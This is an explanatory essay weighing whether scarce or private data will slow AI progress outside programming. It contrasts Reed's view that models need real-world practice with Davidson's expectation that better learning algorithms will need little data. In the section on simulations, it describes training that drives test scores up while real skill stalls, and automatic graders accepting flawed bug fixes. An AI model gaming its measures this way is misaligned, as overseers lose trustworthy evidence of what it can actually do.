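# Whether scarce or private data limits how fast AI improves

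## What the question is and how AI systems use data

Developers train most current AI systems on data such as text, computer code, pictures, recordings, or the results of the system's own practice. Progress has been fastest where such data is plentiful and a computer can check the work. Programming has both advantages, since the internet has a lot of public code and anyone can run a program to see whether it passes its tests. Many other kinds of work leave few or no records, or leave records that firms and hospitals keep in their own files. Some forecasters think AI systems will stay weak at such work until someone collects the missing data, and that collecting it in the real world will be slow. Others think developers will get around this shortage, usually called a data bottleneck, by improving learning methods, generating data with computers, or buying data.

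The answer matters because many forecasters expect that once AI systems can do AI research, they will improve AI software ever faster without needing much more hardware. Forecasters call this period a software intelligence explosion, and it could take place almost entirely inside data centres. If skill at nursing, farming and factory work depends on data that only the outside world can supply, AI systems could be superb at AI research and still unable to run a factory. If it does not, they could soon afterwards be able to do most of the work in the economy. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), disagree on this point.

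### How a model learns

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a passage of text into a prediction of what comes next. The first stage of training, pre-training, sets most of them. The text is split into tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Training lowers the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it) over the whole body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that follows.

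Pre-training takes enormous amounts of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models released with their data and code. Four of the six were pre-trained on 22 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. About 10 trillion of these were synthetic, meaning that a model or a simulation produced them. According to the K2 Team, pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language.

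Developers can also train a model on expert trajectories. These are step-by-step records of a skilled person doing a task, such as every entry and correction an analyst makes while building a spreadsheet. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, works much like pre-training, except that the model learns to predict the expert's next step. Such records are scarce because people publish the finished spreadsheet but not the steps that produced it. Developers therefore pay experts to make them. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. They can instead generate demonstrations with another model, if one already has the skill. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, most of them from two other developers' models.

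In reinforcement learning (RL), a model repeatedly attempts a task and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well, so the model produces its own training data. The developer has to supply the task and a verifier, which is a program, test or judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Many tasks also need an RL environment, a simulated setting in which the model can act. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups in early 2026, give the example of a copy of the Airbnb website. The task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a certain city on certain dates, and the verifier checks the answer.

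RL uses far fewer items than pre-training, though each one costs more. For its largest model, the K2 Team used 5,600 tasks in knowledge work, 7,500 in reasoning, and 15,000 prompts that tested whether the model follows instructions and admits ignorance. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts succeed or all fail, because there is no better attempt to favour. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent. A model therefore needs some ability in a skill before RL can improve it, and that ability usually comes from pre-training or from demonstrations. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a smaller-scale study of chess-playing models, the researchers likewise collected 54 billion tokens of human games for pre-training but only 156,000 puzzles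 for the later stages. In RL, a model earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

A model can train on a single good demonstration, whereas RL needs several attempts with different scores. So Barber and Denain's interviewees found demonstrations more practical than RL in fields where good examples are easy to produce but a trustworthy verifier is hard to build.

In-context learning happens when a model answers using material the user has put in its input, such as a manual, some worked examples or a company's correspondence. The model's parameters do not change. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that accept a million tokens at once, or roughly 800,000 English words. Davidson considers in-context learning much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, meaning that it needs much less data to reach a given level of skill, though he says it still has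 some large weaknesses. The model loses what it learned this way once the material leaves its input. With continual learning, a model would make lasting improvements from experience after it has gone into use.

### The supply of public text

Pre-training takes so much text that an early worry was that the supply would run out. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) wrote *Will we run out of data?* for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, to estimate when this would happen. They estimated the usable stock of public text by human writers at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 they had counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and thought it would last until 2024.

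Two findings by other researchers account for the change. Carefully filtered web pages are at least as good for training as books and scientific papers, and there are far more of them. Models can also be trained on the same text several times and learn almost as much as they would from new text.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), who have since revised their paper, estimated the stock of text by multiplying the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes. At roughly four bytes to a token, and with allowance for the uncertainty in each number, this gave a raw stock of about 510 trillion tokens. They judged that a developer could keep between 10 and 40 per cent of this after filtering, and that training on the remainder repeatedly could be equivalent to having up to about five times as much data. To project demand, they extended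 the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year, and combined the result with a projection of computing power. The final interval is justifiably wide, since the number of pages in the index alone was uncertain by a factor of twelve.

The period they named has now begun. Epoch AI lists about 0.37 trillion training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. A year after Qwen3, *DeepSeek-V4* reported more than 32 trillion, so there was no growth between those two. Each of these sets, like the K2 Team's 22 trillion, is roughly a tenth of the central estimate or less. OpenAI and Google did not disclose how much data they used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and the largest private collections may be bigger. Using up the public stock would not stop progress. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could keep enlarging models on a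 fixed body of text, with gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power, before reaching a plateau.

A limit on total text differs from a gap in one field. The amount of public text could double without adding one record of how a good nurse calms a frightened patient. A gap in one field can also be small enough to fill by paying for new data, while a shortage of total text is too large. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At Barber and Denain's prices, a set of 5,600 knowledge-work tasks like the K2 Team's would cost between about $1 million and $11 million. The two sums are four or five orders of magnitude apart, though the comparison is loose because the K2 Team generated its tasks by machine and a whole profession might need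 many such sets. Villalobos and colleagues left open which valuable skills lack data, a question they said could reveal critical gaps.

### Four ways for data to be missing

When someone says that a field has no data, any of four situations may lie behind the remark, and the debate often merges them.

The records may be public but few. Anyone can read Faroese newspapers and novels, but few exist because the language has fewer than 100,000 speakers. Searching harder will not help, so a developer has to get more out of each page, add synthetic text, or hope that skill in better-documented languages carries over.

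The records may be plentiful but private, as chat messages are. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that messaging apps hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, about twice the raw stock of the public web, and that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about another quadrillion. The obstacles to using this data are privacy, law and the competing interests of its owners, which better learning methods would not remove.

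People may have knowledge that nobody has recorded. A baker can feel when dough is ready, but cookbooks can only describe that feeling. Reed thinks most jobs are like this. The public text about them is description, commentary and advice, with no record of the steps, and he compares training on it to teaching a chess program from chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. Someone could still create the missing records by paying bakers to wear cameras or office workers to record their screens.

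The facts may also be ones that nobody has measured yet. For example, no expert knows whether a medicine that came on the market last year does harm after twenty years of use, so there is nobody to pay for the answer and nothing to film. Unless the answer follows from existing measurements, someone has to run the trial and wait. Reed makes a similar point about markets, where buyers' preferences become visible only once there is something to buy. Villalobos and colleagues, who are more hopeful about data in general, also expected that AI systems would probably have to learn from real-world interaction at some point to surpass human knowledge of the world.

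A field is data-sparse if few usable records of the task exist anywhere. Keeping hospital files private does not by itself make hospital medicine data-sparse.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

These four situations differ in where the missing data are. Forethought also uses a division, which Davidson credits to Herbie Bradley, based on what a developer's existing collection lacks. Data quantity is how much there is of a kind the developer already has, such as Wikipedia articles. Data quality is how well the data show the skill. A model learns more from an expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem than from an average student's. Data coverage is whether the collection includes the skill at all. Davidson's examples are operating factory machines and building a financial model in Excel. A developer with a million finished spreadsheets has quantity, and perhaps quality,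 but no coverage of the steps that produced them.

Epoch AI's estimate is about the quantity of data, adjusted for quality, while the debate over data-sparse fields is mostly about coverage. Greater sample efficiency lets a model learn more from a small collection, but it doesn't help when there are no records to learn from. In that case, the model has to rely on generalisation, which is how far learning on some tasks improves performance on different ones, or its developers have to wait until someone supplies the data.

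### Two ways of forecasting

How much weight forecasters give to data depends a good deal on their method. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) distinguished two methods. One is to extrapolate from what AI systems can do now and how fast that has changed. The other is to estimate, for each field, how much computing power and training data a learner would need, and how many resources it would take to check whether an attempt has succeeded.

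Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought that extending trends often works better for tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level. For tasks they cannot do at all, there is hardly a trend to extend, and people who try tend to imagine a better version of whatever exists. He cites an influential 2013 economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which held that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. Over the following decade, systems that learn from examples proved otherwise. He also cites a 2016 magazine table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which had no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions. AI systems now do poorly in most data-sparse fields, so by Erdil's reasoning forecasters should ask about data and feedback in those fields.

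That method gives less certain answers than it may seem to. Erdil used the human brain as proof of what is sufficient: about 10^15 operations a second, about 10^24 operations over the first thirty years of life, a learning algorithm compact enough to fit in the genome, and as much data as one person takes in over a lifetime. He judged that, for most tasks, developers already had everything except the algorithm. If so, data isn't holding AI back, since people learn trades from a few years of experience and not from trillions of words. But a baker spends those years handling dough and seeing each morning how the bread turned out, and it is far from obvious that any AI company has equivalent data for most kinds of work.

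## The view that progress must wait for real-world practice

If AI companies have no equivalent of a baker's years of experience, the simplest conclusion is that their models will stay poor at baking until they get practice in bakeries. Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, has argued this at length for most kinds of work. He grants that AI systems may soon do all of AI research, but he doesn't think they would then quickly become better than people at everything else. He thinks a data centre full of brilliant models, largely cut off from the economy, would not work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a very large company.

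Reed's argument has four premises. Getting good at most things takes practice. AI companies lack the material their models need for that practice. Greater sample efficiency cannot help, because in most cases the records do not exist. Simulations and synthetic data cannot replace the missing records. He concludes that AI systems will acquire most skills outside programming only by working across the economy, which will be slow and expensive. He recorded a spoken version in August 2026, three months after publishing the essay, and did not change the argument.

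### Practice, and material to practise on

Reed cites the unevenness of models' abilities as evidence that they need practice. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, and still be far from able to practise law. Reed thinks a model's skills improve where it has had a chance to practise. If one general ability lay behind them all, they should improve together. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a compatible explanation of the bar exam result. They say the exam relies heavily on knowledge of the law, which a model can learn from text, and neglects skills that are hard to measure in a standard test.

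Reed also points to how companies build RL environments. According to Mechanize, a start-up that makes them, one engineer spends a week on each environment, and each one fixes a single failure seen in a leading model. An AI company that expected skills to spread widely on their own would have less reason to pay for this work. This evidence is indirect, though, because a company with that expectation might still buy the fixes to get results sooner. Reed concedes that RL may carry over to new tasks better than he thinks. He doubts it because AI companies have used RL heavily for more than a year and have not, in his view, shown that it does. An experiment would be stronger evidence than the lack of published results.

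He says the claim that companies lack suitable material is partly a guess. But he is fairly confident that no AI company has data that would show which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort.

AI companies have a lot of text about war, business and politics, but Reed objects that this text describes the work without recording it. The difference matters because pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token. In a commentary on a game, the next token is whatever the commentator wrote next, so the model gets better at sounding like a commentator, whether or not the advice would win. In the record of a game, the next token is part of a player's move, and a model that predicts strong players well is already playing fairly well. Reed's example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. He says Anthropic's Claude writes compellingly about Dominion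 but isn't great at playing it.

The blog Wyclif's Dust applies a similar idea to plumbing. Text can hold information about both plumbing and actuarial science, but training as a plumber is very different from training as an actuary. The blog draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people can show in practice but have not put into words.

Code is the exception, because a model that correctly predicts the next line of a good program has also written that line. Reed considers this one of many reasons programming has progressed faster than other fields. But a public code archive holds only finished programs and the saved changes to them, and leaves out most of the reading, false starts and conversations behind them. Reed accepts that code is an imperfect case, and thinks this is why companies could not yet hire even superb coding agents outright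 as software engineers.

Computers can also check programs, so fast progress in programming does not by itself show whether the records or the checking mattered more. The answer makes a large difference to Reed's argument, because developers can sometimes build a checker for a field that has few records.

Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, today's researchers and computers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make the same progress in AI programming. He thinks most other tasks are in that position now. For comparison, the 10 million typists whom Villalobos and colleagues imagined would work about 29 billion hours in their year. Nobody could pay for that much labour in every profession. Davidson, who expects much better learning methods, suggests recording 1,000 workers per job for four months, which comes to less than a million hours. Reed's figure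 is more than ten thousand times larger, and nearly all of the difference comes from their assumptions about how well AI will learn.

### A better learner with nothing to learn from

Reed gives two reasons for not relying on AI that learns more efficiently. The first is that the record so far is unimpressive, and he cites the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the gain in capability for a given amount of computing to better data and a smaller part to better algorithms. His more basic reason is that even a far more efficient learner would learn nothing without examples.

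That is true, but which data are relevant depends partly on the learner. A cook who has never made a soufflé can follow a recipe for one, because years of making other dishes have taught her how to fold egg whites without flattening them. The same recipe is of little use to someone who has never cooked. Likewise, a model that generalised better could use text that present models cannot. Reed's claim that the relevant data do not exist therefore depends on his earlier claim that skills carry over poorly from one task to another. If they carry over well, there are more relevant data than he thinks.

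Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different doubt about better learners, suggesting that there may be no single algorithm that learns efficiently in every setting. Their example is in-context learning, which works only for a limited set of tasks.

### Why a simulation might mislead

An AI company could try to generate the missing practice inside its data centre. Reed thinks the company would then have trouble telling whether its models were improving, because nobody can write a good scoring rule for a task they do not understand.

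The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose that a model's score on a simulated test equals its real skill plus an error, because the test leaves some things out. If a developer uses the test once to compare a few models, the highest scorer is probably the most skilled. But if the developer trains a model against the test for millions of rounds, training will raise the error as readily as the skill, and the score can keep climbing after the skill has stopped improving. An isolated company could therefore see its models approach superintelligence on its own tests while they improved little at the actual work. Reed imagines a future model that must judge from a test score alone whether its new algorithm has made its successor better at becoming president of the United States.

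This happens even in programming. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in real open-source software. Reed reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a more serious case in medicine. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old records, such a prescription indicated that the patient had sepsis, but a doctor who has already prescribed the antibiotics doesn't need the warning.

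In both cases the scores overstated how well the systems would do in practice, as one would expect if Reed is right. But people discovered the problem by comparing the scores with maintainers' judgements and with what happened in hospitals. Those comparisons require some contact with the field, but much less than deploying AI systems throughout it would. If such checks are usually enough, a company could do most of its training in simulation and use a small amount of real data to correct its tests.

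Reed extends the argument to continual learning. A company might hope to develop an algorithm that learns very quickly on the job, then deploy it with little knowledge of any trade. Reed replies that the company would need to test candidate algorithms on a varied set of real problems to choose the best one. Reed draws here on Herbie Bradley, an AI policy researcher, who warns forecasters against treating AI companies as "a black box separate from the world". Davidson answers that learning algorithms, unlike trained models, usually transfer well to new fields.

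### What buyers, voters and opponents will do

Reed has another objection to simulation, which he considers more fundamental and more speculative. He argues that buyers reveal their preferences only by buying, so before a product goes on sale, no record of their choices exists for a data centre to obtain. Reed associates this idea with the economist Friedrich Hayek and notes that Ludwig von Mises put it forward earlier, in an essay on whether a socialist economy could do without markets.

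Opponents are similarly hard to plan for. Reed enjoys Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes around twelve hours, and spends weeks planning his strategy before each game. About five minutes in, he finds that his plan has almost nothing to do with what the other players are doing.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, did not have this problem because chess has two players and one player's gain is the other's loss. Game theory shows that in such games each player has a strategy that secures the best result they can guarantee against any opponent, and a program can get close to that strategy by playing itself. When several players bargain and form alliances, a good strategy depends on what the others want and believe. Self-play then teaches a program to deal with copies of itself, which may behave differently from Reed's friends. Politics and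 business are more like Twilight Imperium than chess in this respect.

Reed credits Bradley with a version of the argument that covers the whole economy. As AI systems take over some tasks, the mix of remaining tasks may change. A company would then find it hard to train its models for the next task worth automating until it had seen how businesses reacted to the automation of the last one.

### The slow loop of self-driving cars

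Self-driving cars show how long it can take to learn in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the cars' development with that of AlphaZero, which also improved through a feedback loop. Better software allowed the cars to drive in more realistic conditions, where they collected better data, which engineers used to improve the software again. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player within a few hours, whereas the cars took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limited how much larger each round of the cars' loop could be than the last.

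Suppose a company can safely double the distance its cars drive every year. Going from a thousand miles a year to a billion is a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, so it would take about 20 years however clever the engineers are. A chess program doesn't hurt anyone when it loses, so it can play thousands of games at once from the first day.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the development of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, back 20 years and notes that the company evaluated each stage in painstaking field trials. Rare events also cause delay, according to the magazine Prospect. For example, a car has to learn to avoid a box that falls off the lorry in front, but ordinary driving gives it few chances to practise.

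Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow loops in many other kinds of work. A mistake in booking a trip or answering a customer is less serious than a crash, but still serious enough to make learning from real experience difficult. Because much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, they also think that each sector will need its own loop, and that each organisation may need one for more complex tasks. They expect hard limits on experiments with people, from drug trials to economic policy, because societies will not and should not allow such experiments to multiply for the sake of AI development. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote, "Learning from the internet is over," and argued that AI now has to learn by doing.

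Cars, however, are close to the worst case for this kind of learning, because a mistake can kill someone. Work on them also began years before modern neural networks, so developers spent some of the two decades waiting for better methods. A teenager learns to drive with something like 20 hours of practice, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer. How much driving a learner needs therefore depends heavily on the learner, and the history of self-driving cars can't show how long a better learner would take.

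### Data that cannot exist yet, and data that nobody has collected

Reed groups together two kinds of missing data that support different conclusions. Nobody can know how buyers will react to a product before it goes on sale, or how voters will respond to a candidate before the candidate campaigns. A company can't get this information sooner by spending more, and a better algorithm can only estimate it.

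People who enter a new field also lack practice in it. Founders launch their first product without knowing who will buy it, and new presidents take office without having done the job. They rely on skills they learned elsewhere and correct their mistakes as results come in. So this part of Reed's argument describes a limit on how fast any person or machine can master such work. It is a good argument against forecasts in which an AI system is already superb at business and politics when it is first deployed. But it gives no reason to expect the system to do worse than a human newcomer, unless the system needs more feedback than a person does. That depends on the system's sample efficiency, which Reed had set aside as irrelevant.

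For most existing jobs, the data are missing only because nobody has collected them. Reed acknowledges that an AI company could build factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he argues that this would be very expensive and would still tie AI progress to the company's involvement in the real economy. That seems right, but it is weaker than the conclusion he set out to prove. A company can pay experts to demonstrate a job before it has any product to sell to their employers, as OpenAI reportedly did with former investment bankers. Progress then has to wait for data collection, but not for AI systems to spread through the economy.

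Reed thinks that data collection would itself take years. According to Transformer, he imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and helping the AI when it had problems. He suspects that developers would need months of these recordings just to begin, that the first round would fail, and that they would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks small delays like these would add several years to the whole process. This is a reasonable guess, but he offers no calculation to support it.

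Peter McIntyre, who runs the RL-environment company Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts holds his work back. He gave the example of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Only a few people in the world are very good at such attacks. He also doubts that developers could use plain recordings of experts at work without a lot of preparation, and warns that anyone who goes too fast will "just produce slop". But his example comes from a very small specialism, and experienced nurses and accountants are much easier to find.

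In the Transformer interview, Reed also questioned whether AI systems will soon automate AI research, which his essay had granted. Researchers have to judge which experiments are worth running, coordinate dozens of projects and operate computing clusters the size of small cities, and they keep much of this knowledge in their heads. The argument is less persuasive here than elsewhere. As Davidson notes, AI companies have unrestricted access to AI research because they do it themselves. They can record their own staff and see the results. Chip production, which Reed also lists, mostly happens at other companies, where AI developers don't have this access.

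### How fast automation would go

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy where data build up as a by-product of ordinary activity. In their model, data are specific to a task, but data from one task can also raise productivity in another. Depending on the conditions, the economy ends up either partly or fully automated.

Even when automation is eventually complete, it is always slow in the long run. The share of tasks that people still do falls as a power law, roughly in proportion to t^(−a), where t is time and a is a positive number. If a were 1 and people still did 20 per cent of tasks after ten years, they would do 10 per cent after 20 years and 5 per cent after 40, with each halving taking twice as long as the one before. The early pace depends on how much the data from one task help with others.

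Farboodi and colleagues also found that when capital can accumulate, growth is explosive while wages stagnate in the long run. So the last tasks could take a very long time to automate in an economy that was already growing extraordinarily fast. The model assumes that data come from economic activity, so it can't be used to test whether Reed is right about where they come from.

### Evidence that would count for or against the view

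Reed's argument implies that fields will improve in the order in which AI systems get to practise in them. Programming comes first. Some marketing, communications and legal work should also come early, because AI companies use that work themselves. Work where customers share their records and mistakes do little harm should come next. Work where mistakes are dangerous or results take years to appear should come late. Reed suggests that AI companies may take over industries one at a time and run the businesses themselves to get the data. He also thinks that the owners of this data have more bargaining power than they realise.

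If he is right, a model that is much better than its predecessor at AI research should be hardly any better at nursing until someone supplies records of nursing. Models that score well in simulated workplaces should often do worse in real ones. Evidence against him would include models that do well in fields where they have seen almost no examples, or that reach an expert's level with about as much experience as an apprentice gets. Robots that learned mostly in simulation and then worked reliably in ordinary homes would also count against him, as would rapid progress in a field with few records but a good way to check results.

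The speed of progress is a less useful test, because several forecasts could fit the same history. Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic change to take decades and do not find the usual idea of superintelligence coherent. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years. Davidson guesses that, in competitive industries, AI systems will learn to automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. A delay of three or four years would fit Reed's forecast better than Davidson's, but cautious customers or new regulations could also cause it. A more telling sign would be AI improving in field after field only once developers had obtained data from that field.

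## The view that better learning methods will make little data enough

Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, agrees with Reed that today's models would need an enormous amount of data to do every job in the economy. But he expects that before AI does those jobs, AI systems working almost entirely inside data centres will become superhuman at AI research and then invent a learning algorithm that needs no more experience than a person does. A few months of ordinary recordings might then be enough for an AI to learn a trade.

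### Which data would run short, and when

In the Forethought essay, Davidson divides the coming years into three phases, which he expects to overlap. In the first, scaling, developers carry on much as they do now until AI systems match people at AI research. In the second, the software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve very quickly at AI research and perhaps much more slowly at other work. In the third, broad deployment, they learn thousands of specific jobs from data about those jobs.

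Davidson has studied the scaling phase least, and it is where he thinks data could cause the most serious delay. Limits on data quantity and quality already reduce what developers gain from larger pre-training runs. Coverage may also become a problem, because there is plenty of public code but few records show research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. If RL continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to make data for most parts of a researcher's job, by recording screens or building many RL environments. Davidson's optimism is therefore mostly about what happens once AI systems can do AI research, and he leaves open how long it will take to reach that point.

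He expects no serious shortage of data quantity during the explosion. Forecasters predict an explosion by extrapolating software progress, which means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data. Researchers also need to run more experiments, but they can reuse the same data for all of them. He worries more about quality and coverage, for reasons explained below. When AI is deployed broadly, the main shortage will be of coverage, because companies will have trained their systems for AI research and will have few records of most other jobs.

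### A field whose records the companies own

Outsiders can read an AI company's papers, but they see few of the failed experiments and abandoned ideas behind them. The company has those records and can make more. Suppose its model is bad at deciding how large an experiment should be. The company can study the bad decisions, ask its researchers for better ones, write a test, train the model and put it back to work. It can't do the same for a model that manages a hospital ward unless a hospital cooperates. Davidson adds that AI systems could do much of this work, by thinking for a long time to produce good demonstrations and by designing tests and RL environments. Human experts could help until fairly late in the intelligence explosion.

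AI developers own the records of their own research, but their systems are not yet as good at real research as they are at tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared popular forecasts with internal figures from OpenAI and Google for the length of task that AI systems complete 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolations from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap is that large where developers have the best access to such records, it could be larger in fields where they have almost none.

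Davidson says the explosion starts when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Together they would achieve much more than either alone, perhaps as much as ten times the labour. But research also needs computing power, and he attributes about half of progress to labour, so software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5 is roughly 3) and AI as a whole about twice as fast.

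Davidson expects AI systems at that point to be faster, more knowledgeable and far more numerous than human researchers, but still worse at learning from a few examples. This would be a problem in the parts of AI research that produce hardly any data to learn from. Davidson says people would keep doing those parts. Without people, he thinks, AI systems would get through them clumsily, with constant checking, and make up the lost time on other work.

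A reader who commented on the essay in Forethought's newsletter objected that accelerating progress might be impossible until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people. The reader argued that researchers need taste, which goes out of date as methods change, and that a slow learner can't renew it quickly enough. If that is right, AI systems that learn this efficiently would have to exist before the explosion that Davidson expects to produce them.

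### Two delays that Davidson concedes

New techniques would arrive without a body of human writing about them. Today's models learned how the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, works from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs. They would have learned much less from the original paper alone. When an AI system invents a successor to the Transformer, a handful of machine-written papers won't make up for the lack of such material. The system could then fall behind human researchers on the techniques it invented, even if it matched them on those it inherited, a disadvantage Davidson calls a paradigm tax.

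A company could teach its models a new technique by generating a large and varied set of examples of it in use, although with current methods models often learn less from purely synthetic data than from a mixture that includes human work. It could also improve the models' sample efficiency or in-context learning, or avoid techniques they understand poorly and lose the benefits. Davidson expects the difficulty with new techniques to disappear late in the intelligence explosion, once AI systems can master an idea from a short description. They would then learn new techniques better than people do, because thousands of copies could practise at once.

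The other delay concerns data quality. Davidson uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. So far developers have moved towards this ceiling, first by filtering out poor web pages and then by also paying specialists. Former investment bankers reportedly earned about $150 an hour making demonstrations for OpenAI. To go above the ceiling, developers couldn't just hire better people. An AI system would have to make better examples than any it had seen, for instance by spending far longer than usual on a problem and then training its successor to give the improved answer straight away. That takes computing power, which would be scarce during the explosion.

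Davidson is confident that this can work, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. An expert can set a task that no person could complete and still recognise success. His reasoning is strongest for programming and mathematics, and weaker for research taste, since finding out whether an idea was good may require an expensive experiment.

Forecasters extrapolate past gains in efficiency, and Davidson thinks better data may account for a large fraction of those gains. If better data becomes harder to make just as the explosion begins, the forecasts, including his own, are too fast. But data quality in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for some time, and if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. He would be surprised if the two delays together made the explosion take more than twice as long, though he gives no calculation for this judgement.

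### Why a slower explosion could still accelerate

Suppose three equal steps of progress would take 12, 6 and 3 months if human data were still useful. If losing that data makes every step 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each step still takes half as long as the one before. Davidson thinks the loss of human data would work like this. A system that has moved beyond human data can't use it for the next step or the one after, so the later step isn't slowed any more than the earlier one.

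The argument fails if the handicap grows. If the three steps took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as they otherwise would, each would last 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Something like this could happen for a while, because the first new technique may resemble the Transformer closely enough for old tutorials to help, while the third may have almost nothing in common with it. But the handicap from this cause would stop growing once human writing was no help at all. Davidson allows for a single slowdown of this kind.

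A fixed wait would have a more lasting effect. If each step also needed six months of evidence from the outside world, the steps would take 18, 12 and 9 months instead of 12, 6 and 3, and no later step could take less than six. The pace of progress therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems can make the missing data themselves. Faster systems produce examples faster, but clinical trials and growing seasons would still take as long as they do now. AI research mostly avoids such waits because its experiments run on computers, although large training runs also take time. Davidson notes that companies would probably have to use less computing power for training if the intelligence explosion became very fast.

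He also describes something that could stop the acceleration. Forecasters often measure the strength of the feedback by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, and a step that multiplies software efficiency by k takes k^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous step. With r = 2 and k = 4, each step takes half as long as the last, as in the example above. Making every step 50 per cent longer leaves r unchanged.

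But some improvements to algorithms pay off only in larger training runs, which use more computing power and data. Davidson suggests that progress might be half as fast if training runs could not grow, and that this would halve r. In the example, r would fall to 1, so each step would take as long as the one before. If r fell below 1, each step would take longer than the last. He thinks this could very plausibly block an explosion, but he classes it as a shortage of computing power, not data. The distinction hardly matters for data-sparse fields, because his forecast for them depends on a learning algorithm that the explosion is supposed to produce.

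### Whether a learning algorithm works outside the data centre

Davidson sees several ways to reach human sample efficiency. He is unsure about training from scratch, because nobody knows how much more efficiently language models learn now than they used to. He has more hope for in-context learning, but thinks it would require a model to store its reasoning as internal numbers instead of words, which is known as neuralese. AI systems could also produce synthetic data from a few real examples, or search for a new method. He cites human beings as evidence that an efficient algorithm is possible.

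The algorithm would then have to work in fields where nobody had tried it. Davidson agrees with the common objection that trained neural networks transfer badly between fields, but the methods used to train them can transfer well. A network trained on chess is no good at Go, but the AlphaZero training procedure can produce a strong network for either game. Researchers designed the Transformer to process text, and it turned out to work for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, a physicist can't practise medicine but could have learned it instead of physics. The human brain evolved for life on the savannah, yet it can learn algebra and accountancy.

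AlphaZero and the Transformer are weaker support than they appear. In both cases the method worked in new fields but still needed plenty of data in each. AlphaZero learned Go from millions of games against itself, which it could play because a computer can simulate the rules exactly. These examples show that one method can learn many subjects when data is abundant. Davidson needs to show that a method which learns from little data in one field will do so in others, and only human learning, the third of his examples, shows that.

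Human learning is good evidence for this view, with some qualifications. It evolved in the physical world and later proved useful for abstract work, whereas an algorithm developed in a data centre would have to start with abstract work and transfer to the physical world. People have also designed their alphabets, tools and offices to suit human abilities, so human brains fit this work partly because the work was made to fit them. And learners often gain efficiency by making assumptions that only hold for some tasks. A network that assumes neighbouring pixels are related needs fewer photographs to learn from, but that assumption doesn't help with a company's accounts. Similarly, an algorithm developed on digital tasks might depend on instant feedback, perfect records and the chance to retry without consequences, all of which are rare in nursing.

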